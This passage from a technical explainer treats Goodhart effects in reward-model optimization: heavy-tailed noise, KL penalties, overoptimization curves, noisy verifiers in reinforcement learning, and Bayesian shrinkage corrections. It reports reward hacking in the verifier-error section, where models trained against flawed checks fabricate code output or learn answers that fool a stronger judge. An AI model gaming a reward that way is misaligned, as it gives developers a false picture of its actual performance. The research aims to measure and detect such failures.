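In the light-tailed theorem, by contrast, the average V grows without limit. The theorem requires that V has no upper bound and that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, which holds for normal noise. For any level c, an option worth less than c needs an error above t − c to pass, while an option worth more than c + 1 can pass with an error one point smaller. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so options worth less than c disappear from the selection. This holds for every c, so the average V eventually exceeds any level. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, an option worth 2 is about 80 million times as likely as an option worth 0 to reach a score of 10.

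Kwa and his coauthors call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic," meaning only that optimizing ends up no better than not optimizing. When V and X are independent, selecting for a high score cannot do worse than that. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, a score of at least t requires V to be at least t − x, and setting a minimum for V cannot lower its average. Since this is true for every error, it is true overall. A lack of improvement can still be a bad outcome if the starting point was an AI model that needed the training to be safe.

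Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 options. In most cases, they gave V twice the standard deviation of the noise. With normal noise, V kept rising as the number of options grew. In five of six combinations with heavier-tailed noise, V peaked at around 100 or 1,000 options and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With noise from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, V never rose much above zero.

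These theorems describe the limit, and V can fall on the way there even when the noise is light-tailed. This can happen with the rare errors of 20 points. Because they are bounded, an option with a score of at least t must be worth at least t − 20, so V eventually grows without limit. Gui and colleagues show that V is guaranteed never to fall along the way exactly when the noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never bends upward. Normal and two-sided exponential noise meet this condition. If two options have the same score but different true values, the less valuable one must have the larger error. When both scores rise by a point, log-concavity ensures that the larger error becomes rarer by at least as large a factor as the smaller one. A higher score therefore never shifts the odds towards the less valuable option. For any noise that is not log-concave, there is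 some distribution of true values for which a higher score can mean a lower average V.

A decline may also start too late to matter. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with a bounded V, very heavy-tailed noise (a t-distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom) made V fall clearly within 512 options. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at 512 options, although the theory implies that it eventually returns to its average.

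### Why a KL penalty does not rule this out

Developers who penalize KL divergence during training hope that keeping the model close to its starting point will limit the damage from errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, because some distributions have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

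The proof constructs such a distribution by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of all scores above t to k/t, leaving their relative proportions unchanged. These scores all exceed t, so together they add at least about k to the average. The KL divergence is at most roughly (k/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)). Under heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

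For instance, suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and the aim is to raise the average by at least 10. Giving scores above 1,000 a total probability of 1% achieves this with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving scores above one million a total probability of 1 in 100,000 achieves it with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed, raising the threshold would increase the KL divergence needed for the same gain.

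A second theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence also bounds its average, and the average returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. So when V is light-tailed and the noise makes the score heavy-tailed, a model can have an enormous average score with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in V. A third theorem extends the result from distributions of scores to language models, which build a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assumes the score depends only on the finished text.

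These theorems establish that such models exist, but training might not find them, so Kwa and colleagues also tried training one. They treated the output of a reward model as V and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, while adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote text consisting largely of "the", and its proxy score passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward would have prevented this. But a cap causes a different problem when true values are heavy-tailed. For example, once a stock-trading agent's loss is large enough to reach the cap, a larger loss doesn't lower its reward any further.

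When V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises V without limit. A weaker penalty means a higher pressure b in soft optimization, and independent noise does not change how soft optimization reweights V. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues covers all light tails, but exactly exponential ones need an exception. With such tails, once b exceeds the rate at which the score's tail falls, the average of exp(bU) is infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum.

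Other penalties can prevent unbounded growth in the score where a KL divergence penalty does not. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limiting the Rényi divergence does this for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### When the noise depends on the true value

Unbiased, light-tailed noise does not guarantee that the true value V keeps rising with harder optimization if the spread of the noise depends on V. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is conditionally unbiased, and the noise is light-tailed because at every value of V it is either normal or zero.

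Kwa and colleagues use this example in a footnote and give the limit of V, as the required score t rises, as 0. The limit is actually 1:

1. An option can score at least t by being worth at least t with no noise, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). Or it can be worth some v between −1 and 1 and have an error of at least t − v, which has a probability of roughly exp(−(t − v)²/8). For large t, the second route is far likelier.
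2. Among options that take the second route, the chance of passing depends on v. Expanding the square gives exp(−t²/8) × exp(tv/4) × exp(−v²/8), and only the last two factors involve v.
3. As t grows, the factor exp(tv/4) outweighs everything else that depends on v, including the original distribution of V. The selected options therefore crowd towards the largest v in the noisy range, which is 1.

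The selected options are worth about 0.77 on average at t = 20 and about 0.96 at t = 100. The footnote's main point still holds, because the limit is finite either way. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 at every true value, an option with score u would be worth u/5 on average, which grows without limit as u increases. Removing the noise from the best and worst options therefore makes strong optimization less useful, because the best options can no longer reach the very highest scores.

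The selected options can also be worse than a random pick. If the noisy range ran from −3 to −1 instead, the same derivation would give a limit of −1. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for a bounded V and normal noise whose spread varies continuously with V. If the noise is most spread out at a single value of V, strong selection drives V to that value, even if it is the worst one available.

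Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study this effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the scores of each kind are normal around those values. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n picks more right answers at first, because their scores are higher on average, and then fewer and fewer. Eventually it is almost always wrong. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

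n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If right answers have a standard deviation of 1 and wrong answers 1.5, the formula gives about 7 options. Lowering the standard deviation of wrong answers to 1.25 raises that to about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide to where the harm begins, but it shows that a small difference in spread can move that point a lot.

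When the noise is heavy-tailed and its distribution depends on the true value, optimizing harder can make the outcome worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the noise has zero mean and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. Selecting for ever higher scores then drives the average V to minus infinity. Checking that the proxy is unbiased and equally accurate for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

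### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Two papers name these outcomes but define the names differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect "weak" if the correlation between U and V among the top scores goes to zero, and "strong" if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look mainly at the average of V. In their "benign" case, the correlation among top scores goes to zero but V still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, V stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it goes to its minimum.

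| Case | Average V as pressure rises | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and X normal and independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| V uniform, X exponential, independent | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| V uniform, X power-law, independent | Rises, then returns to its overall average | Strong | Weak |
| Worse options have heavier-tailed noise | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

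The 2025 labels are more useful to someone who cares about V, because the correlation among top scores can mislead. For normal V and X, the correlation goes to zero even though V keeps rising. For power-law noise it becomes negative, but this doesn't mean that the selected options are worse than average. An option with a lower V needs a larger error to reach a high threshold, and power-law errors tend to exceed the required amount by a margin proportional to that amount. So among the options that pass, those with lower V tend to have higher scores. What Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

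El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated log-normal noise with a uniform V and found a rise, a fall and a second, higher rise, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem for bounded V covers log-normal noise and implies that V must eventually return to its average, so any second rise would be temporary.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study correlated V and X. If both are normal and V has the larger variance, V still rises, but the correlation changes how fast. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly when V is close to its minimum of zero, so selecting for high scores drives V to zero. V falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The noise in this example is always positive and is larger on average for worse options, so the proxy is not conditionally unbiased.

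### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, both now old and small. The Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is far from the extreme scores at low KL divergence that the heavy-tailed theorems require.

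A light-tailed score suggests that the noise is light-tailed too, but does not show that it is independent of V. Kwa and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues had seen true performance fall under strong optimization, which should not happen with light-tailed, independent noise. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, though they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

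Newer measurements support the concern about dependence. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question, and checked whether the highest-scoring answers were correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score did at least as well as the average answer. In the other six, all of which involved writing code, they did worse. With a 7B Starling model, in one of those six, picking the best-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random.

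The spread of the highest scores was no better than chance at predicting where limiting n would help. The score's tail alone is therefore a poor guide to whether strong selection is safe, and methods that rely on it, such as *Best-of-Tails* (2026), warrant caution. In a separate test with 256 answers to each math problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. This is reassuring for searches of up to 256 answers, but the test would not have revealed a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores.

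## Telling noise from other errors in a learned reward model

The tail of a reward model's scores is a poor guide to whether harder optimization is safe. A more direct check is to optimize at increasing pressure and plot the average proxy score and average true value of the chosen outputs. Experiments use a gold reward in place of the true value, usually from a larger reward model, an answer key, or tests that a program has to pass.

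### Reading the two curves

The gap between the proxy and gold curves is the expected disappointment. Almost any kind of error widens it, so the shape of the gold curve is more useful for telling errors apart. In the simplest case, independent normal noise, plotting the gold score against the proxy score gives a straight line with a slope s between 0 and 1, whether the outputs come from best-of-n or soft optimization. A developer can estimate s before optimizing by scoring a random sample of outputs both ways and fitting a line. If the gold score later drops below that line, independent normal noise is not the whole explanation.

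| Gold reward as pressure rises | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the proxy | Independent normal noise |
| Levels off | Noise with an exponential tail, true values near their maximum, or a proxy trained on too little data |
| Rises, then falls | Heavy-tailed noise, rare large errors, noise that depends on V, or errors that are not noise |

Systematic errors do not average zero among outputs of equal true value. For example, a reward model may give extra points for long answers. If true value falls as optimization increases, the fall does not show whether these errors or something else caused it. If true value keeps growing, that is reassuring only up to the amount of optimization tested.

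The scale of the plot also matters. Reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and the units may not match those of the gold reward. If each score is divided by its own standard deviation, the slope under normal noise is the correlation, √s, instead of s. When the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the slope is 0.71 instead of 0.5. The gap between the two rescaled scores also no longer measures disappointment.

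### Where gold reward starts to fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of these curves in 2022, using models that are now old. Their gold reward was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained the proxies on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

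Gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β ln d)

In both curves, α describes the initial rise and β the bend. When β = 0, the curves become the straight line expected under independent normal noise. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near that point.

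Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they had results for larger n. The formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The added range was smaller than the values of n suggest, because increasing n sixtyfold raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell off less as optimization continued. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

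"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that simple noise could not be the only cause of the fall in gold reward, because under the regressional Goodhart identity the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward. The paper attributes the initial shortfall in gold reward to noise and most of the later fall to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are very long.

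The conclusion is sound, but the attribution is an interpretation that the experiments did not test separately. Kwa and colleagues favor a different explanation, dependence between the noise and the true value, which would also fit the fall. Random labeling mistakes would not explain it because the gold model's labels contained none, so the errors came from what the proxies failed to learn.

The early gap is also not a reliable measure of noise, because Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's preferences as closely as possible on a validation set. Rescaling brings a proxy closer to being calibrated, and a fully calibrated proxy has no gap under independent normal noise.

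These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and although its proxy score was much higher, its gold score was −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

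### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in their 2026 paper, based on a simple model:

1. There is a large set of possible responses, whose true values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ.
2. A dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their values.
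3. Each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability p.
4. A policy sees the comparisons and the relevant responses, then picks one. It has to stay within a KL divergence K of a starting policy that knows nothing about the values.

Whatever method the policy uses, its average gain in true value is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the ceiling on V, described earlier, for a given KL divergence. The limit from M comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one of them gives only the average value. At best, the policy finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

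To show that a policy can come close to this bound, they pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes no more than M comparisons and gives a full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of the relevant ranked responses, with at most e^K members, and picks the best. Choosing the best of k responses in this way costs a KL divergence of at most ln k. When K and p√(2M) are large, the gain is close to

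σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}).

Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

Random mistakes in the comparisons do not change this form. In the noisy version, the better response is more likely to win a comparison but can lose, especially when the two are close in value. The policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. Because the mistakes are independent, they tend to cancel out as the number of opponents grows.

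Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL divergence K grow in line with ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. In best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1 for large n, so the number of options n should grow roughly in proportion to M. Extra data helps little, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

A developer can't calculate a number from the rule, because it depends on p, which describes how well comparisons carry over between prompts and is unknown for a real reward model. The two bounds are also far apart. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the constructed policy ranks about 775 responses, whereas the upper bound is 600,000.

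The formula predicts that gold reward will level off, not fall, once K passes the limit set by the data. The proxy in the proof is the average true value given the comparisons, so it is calibrated, and a larger KL budget can never reduce the expected gain. Any harm from optimizing past the limit therefore comes from ways in which a trained reward model differs from this ideal one.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, and they fitted these values with a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M).

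With error-free labels, the fits explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Another test used 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's preference. The fits still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. Soft optimization gave similar results to best-of-n.

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, which fitted far worse. They are weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm, because the two fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy and the plain logarithm fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The fits concern only how high gold reward peaks, not the advice about how K should grow.

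### Random and systematic errors in training

Random labeling mistakes barely changed the pattern in that experiment, but they could have averaged out in the proxy before anyone optimized against it. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 put errors directly into the rewards used for reinforcement learning. In most of them, a verifier (a program or another model) marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes answers marked right more likely. V is 1 if the answer is actually right and 0 if it is wrong, and U is the verifier's mark.

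Suppose that the verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, at random. Then

E[U | V] = f + (1 − f − r) × V.

Training usually compares each answer's mark with the average mark for other answers to the same question. This cancels the constant f and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − f − r. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that random errors slow learning but don't change its outcome as long as J is positive. At J = 0 the model doesn't learn systematically, and below zero it gets worse.

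Experiments mostly support this, though the errors reduced performance somewhat. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model reached 72% on a math benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained a model to write code and sometimes reversed all the marks for a group of answers to one problem. This reverses the group's learning signal, so if it happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one. With p up to 20%, the average score was within one percentage point of error-free training, though the uncertainty was larger than that. Flipping the marks of 10% of answers individually lowered the score more, by about 3.6 points at the best checkpoint.

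Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors they added each time training returned to a problem. Such errors can still mislead best-of-n, which may score each output only once. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model in small steps over many outputs, strengthening whatever the accepted outputs have in common. Because these errors aren't tied to any feature of the outputs, they tend to cancel out over many steps.

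A fixed error can be tied to such a feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two models that started with about 20% of answers correct. The table shows the percentage correct after training.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
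| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors did some harm, especially to OLMo, but far less than most of the systematic false acceptances did. The two keywords had different effects because the models learned different behavior along with each. With "Certainly", a model added the word to mostly correct reasoning, and progress stalled once the verifier accepted nearly everything. With "python", it wrote code and made up its output.

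The error rate before training did not predict how much the errors would harm training. Egashira and colleagues got a worse result when they accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when they accepted them on both sides, even though this halved the range of wrong answers accepted. An instruction-tuned Qwen model learned almost normally with an error triggered by writing "python", because it never wrote that word during training.

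They also made the "python" error fire only half the time, and the models no longer exploited it. The error then had a fixed part, its average of 0.5, and a fresh part, the random variation around that average. The models probably stopped exploiting it because a wrong answer containing "python" earned only 0.5 on average, while a right answer earned 1. When the error always fired, both answers earned 1, so solving the problem earned no extra reward.

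Systematically rejecting correct answers did much less harm, because a model can often avoid whatever triggers the rejection. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

A wrong answer key is also a fixed error, but it gives the model no trick that works on every question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a math model on reference answers that were all wrong, taken from the same model's earlier mistakes. The model scored 8 to 10 points below one trained on correct answers. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work's data were right.

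The formula for random errors does not fit this experiment. If every reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects all right answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and the model should get worse. Instead, its single-attempt accuracy rose slightly, about as much as if training had rewarded only the correct answer format.

A correction designed for random errors also gave no consistent benefit when Zhu and Kang made half of the reference answers wrong, even with the true error rates. It is one of the corrections from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which treat errors as random flips at fixed rates and adjust training to compensate. In that paper, the corrections improved results with both artificial and real verifier errors.

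Some fixed errors are thus more dangerous than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In one of these studies, weak tests for computer programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on math.

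Real verifiers can produce the warning pattern even when researchers don't add errors to them. Plesner and colleagues replaced their code tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted whether each test would pass. The predicted reward kept rising while the reward from actually running the tests peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the reward from running the tests reached 0.87, close to the 0.90 from error-free training. Each result comes from a single run.

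### Testing a new reward model

Developers often have no gold reward, but they can choose outputs with one proxy and score the winners with a second one trained on different data. If both proxies are conditionally unbiased and their errors are independent, selecting with the first doesn't bias the second's errors, so the second score rises by the true gain on average.

If the two proxies' errors are positively correlated, the gap between their scores underestimates the disappointment. Suppose both have normal errors of equal size with correlation ρ. The second proxy's average error among the winners is then ρ times the first's, so the gap is only 1 − ρ times the disappointment. In the earlier best-of-100 example with equal variances, the first score rises by 3.55 and the true value by 1.77. With ρ = 0.5, the second score rises by 2.66, so the gap between the proxies is 0.89, half the disappointment.

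Reward models have no common scale, so it helps to express both scores in standard deviations from the average for unselected outputs to the same prompt. If the two scores are jointly normal, the winners' average second score should equal their average first score times the correlation between the proxies. With a correlation of 0.6, for example, winners that average 3 on the first proxy should average 1.8 on the second. A shortfall that grows with selection pressure suggests that the first proxy's errors are worse among the outputs it scores highest, although the second proxy could also be the cause.

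Selecting outputs by the first proxy normally causes some growth in disagreement between the two proxies. A developer can remove this effect by ranking outputs by the sum of the two standardized scores instead, then record the gap between each winner's two scores. The sum and difference of the scores have zero covariance. If the scores are jointly normal, the sum and difference are therefore independent, and the typical gap among winners should stay the same at any optimization pressure. If the gap grows, the scores are not jointly normal at the top.

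To see why comparing proxies reveals noise, suppose each proxy independently makes rare errors of 20 points. With ten options, the winner almost never has such an error, so the proxies agree on its score. With 10,000 options, the winner almost certainly has one in one proxy, so its scores differ by 20 points.

Both tests miss errors that the proxies share. Two reward models trained on different data may still both favor long answers if the people who labeled both datasets did. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In another study they review, a model trained against one judge learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as the gold standard.

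A small sample of outputs is therefore worth checking by hand or with a trusted test at several points in training. The sample should come from everything the current model produces, not just the outputs selected for high scores, because selection raises the share of errors even when they are random. If errors are random, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts stays constant. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues where the verifier accepted near misses, that share rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps.

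A rising gold curve also needs a comparison run with random rewards. In a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a math benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gold reward can therefore rise substantially even when the proxy carries no information about the true objective. Researchers disagree about why this happened; one suggestion is that the model had already seen the benchmark's questions.

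## Correcting the estimates with a prior

Someone who knows roughly how noisy a score is can allow for the noise before choosing, without collecting any new data. Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as evidence about an option's true value and combining it with what the chooser already knew about options of that kind. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before anyone has seen the scores.
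2. Describe the noise, meaning how much the score of an option with a given true value could vary.
3. Combine these with the observed scores by Bayes' rule. This gives each option a posterior distribution, which shows how likely each possible true value now is.
4. Rank the options by the averages of these distributions, called posterior means, and use the winner's posterior mean as the forecast of its value.

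The posterior mean is E[V | U], so the procedure turns a conditionally unbiased proxy into a calibrated one. When the prior and the noise are both normal, the posterior mean is μ + s(u − μ), as before, but s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) now uses each option's own noise variance. Noisier scores have a smaller s, so they move a larger fraction of the way to μ. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

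### Why expected disappointment falls to zero

Let M be an option's posterior mean given the scores of all the options, and let c be the chosen option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out the proof:

1. Take any particular set of scores. The chooser has nothing else to go on, so these scores settle which option is c, and M(c) is a fixed number.
2. Given these scores, the average true value of option c is M(c), by the definition of a posterior mean.
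3. M(c) − V(c) therefore averages zero for every set of scores, and so it averages zero overall.

The proof doesn't depend on how the chooser picks c from the scores. Provided that the forecast is the posterior mean, expected disappointment is zero whether the chooser takes the option with the highest posterior mean, the highest raw score or the lowest raw score. The errors in the posterior means average zero given any set of scores, so selecting by score cannot bias them. This answers a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* who objected that the adjusted estimates would have the same problem as the original ones. If the chooser also acted on a private tip, the posterior would have to take the tip into account for the result to hold.

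Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also gives the best results on average, because for any set of scores, that option is worth at least as much on average as any other, including the one with the highest raw score.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also raises a puzzle. If the prior is very wide, s is close to 1 and the posterior means almost equal the raw scores, yet choosing by raw scores leads to disappointment and choosing by posterior means is supposed to avoid it. The proof assumes that the true values are as spread out as the prior implies. If they are, the best option is usually so far ahead that noise doesn't change which option wins. With ten options and a noise variance of 1, the winner's raw score is too high by 1.09 on average when the true values have a variance of 1, but by only 0.15 when they have a variance of 100. Someone who adopts a very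 wide prior out of ignorance, when the true values are close together, will keep most of the disappointment.

### When the correction changes the choice

Suppose that true values have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and that two options have the following scores:

| Option | Score | Noise variance | s | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

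A has twice B's score, but B is worth twice as much on average. Most of A's lead is probably noise.

If both options had the same noise variance and the same prior, their scores would shrink by the same factor towards the same mean, so their order would stay the same and only the forecast would change. Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated product tests in which every version had equally noisy results. Choosing by the uncorrected averages limited regret best, although other methods often gave better forecasts.

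Even when the noise is equal, the correction can change the ranking if the options come from different populations. Suppose s is 0.5 for two options. One scores 2 and comes from a group that averages 0, and the other scores 1.5 and comes from a group that averages 1. Their posterior means are 1 and 1.25, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

The shape of the noise also affects whether a higher score indicates a better option. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a higher score never means a lower posterior mean when the noise is normal and equally large for every option, and gives a counterexample with other noise. If an option is worth −1 or +1 and the error is −10 or +10, an option that scores 9 must be worth −1, and one that scores −9 must be worth +1. The rare errors of 20 points in the earlier example likewise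 make an option that scores 3 a better choice than one that scores 20.

### When the prior or the noise variance is wrong

Suppose an analyst believes that A's noise variance is 0.5 when it is actually 4. A's posterior mean becomes 3/1.5, or 2.0, so the analyst chooses A. But A is worth only 0.6 on average, 1.4 less than the forecast and 0.6 less than B. A smaller error would have led to the same choice, because the analyst would choose A for any assumed noise variance below 1.5.

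Mistakes in the prior can also reverse the choice. A wins if the analyst sets the prior variance above 3.5 or the prior mean above 1. The prior mean matters more for A because it has a weight of 80% in A's posterior mean and only 20% in B's. An optimistic prior therefore favors the options the analyst knows least about.

If all the options have the same prior and equally large normal noise, a wrong variance changes the forecast but not which option is chosen. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the winner's score is 3.55 above average and half of that gain is real. Someone who assumes that 80% of it is real will overestimate the winner's value by 1.06 on average, compared with 1.77 without any correction. Someone who assumes that only 20% is real will underestimate it by 1.06 on average.

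### Learning the prior from the options

A chooser with many comparable options can estimate the prior from their scores. The average score is an estimate of μ. If the noise is independent of the true values, the variance of the scores is Var(V) + Var(X), so subtracting the noise variance gives an estimate of Var(V). For example, if the scores average 5 with a variance of 4, and the noise variance is 1, the estimated variance of the true values is 3 and s is 0.75. An option that scores 9 then has a posterior mean of 8.

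This method is called empirical Bayes. A hierarchical model gives μ and Var(V) their own prior distributions, so the posterior means also account for uncertainty about these parameters. Smith and Winkler use a version that shrinks each score towards a weighted average of a prior mean and the average of the observed scores.

In his July 2026 post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman points out that his 2007 article on decision trees also used hierarchical models. He describes the article's many two-way choices and Smith and Winkler's single choice among many options as cases of one general principle.

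*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007) describes hypothetical school districts that must each choose between two ways of teaching mathematics. Each method's true results vary between districts around an average for that method. The posterior mean for a method in one district is a weighted average of the district's own average test result and the method's overall average. The weight on the district's result is proportional to the number of students tested divided by the variance among students, and the weight on the overall average is proportional to 1 divided by the variance among districts. The model therefore pools all the students if the districts do not differ at all, and leaves each district's own average almost unchanged if they differ enormously.

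Rogard and colleagues choose the method with the highest posterior mean in each district, but they value the district at the posterior average of whichever method is truly better there. This is what a perfectly informed choice would be worth, and it exceeds the highest posterior mean by the expected regret. Anyone who used it to forecast the results of the actual choices would still be disappointed.

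The parametric bootstrap is a correction that needs no prior. It treats the estimated difference between the two methods as the true difference, calculates how large the bias would then be, and subtracts it. The bias is largest when the methods are nearly equal, but in those cases noise tends to exaggerate the difference between them. Because a larger difference implies a smaller bias, the correction then tends to be too small.

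Empirical Bayes has two practical weaknesses. First, the estimated prior is rough when there are few options. For example, the sample variance of five normally distributed scores has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance. Second, the chooser has to know the noise variance, and scoring the options repeatedly measures only the fresh noise. Fixed noise looks the same as real differences between options, so the estimate of Var(V) is too high and the scores shrink too little. For a reward model, estimating s from the slope of gold score against proxy score, as described earlier, avoids this second problem because the slope reflects both kinds of noise.

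### Dawid's selection paradox

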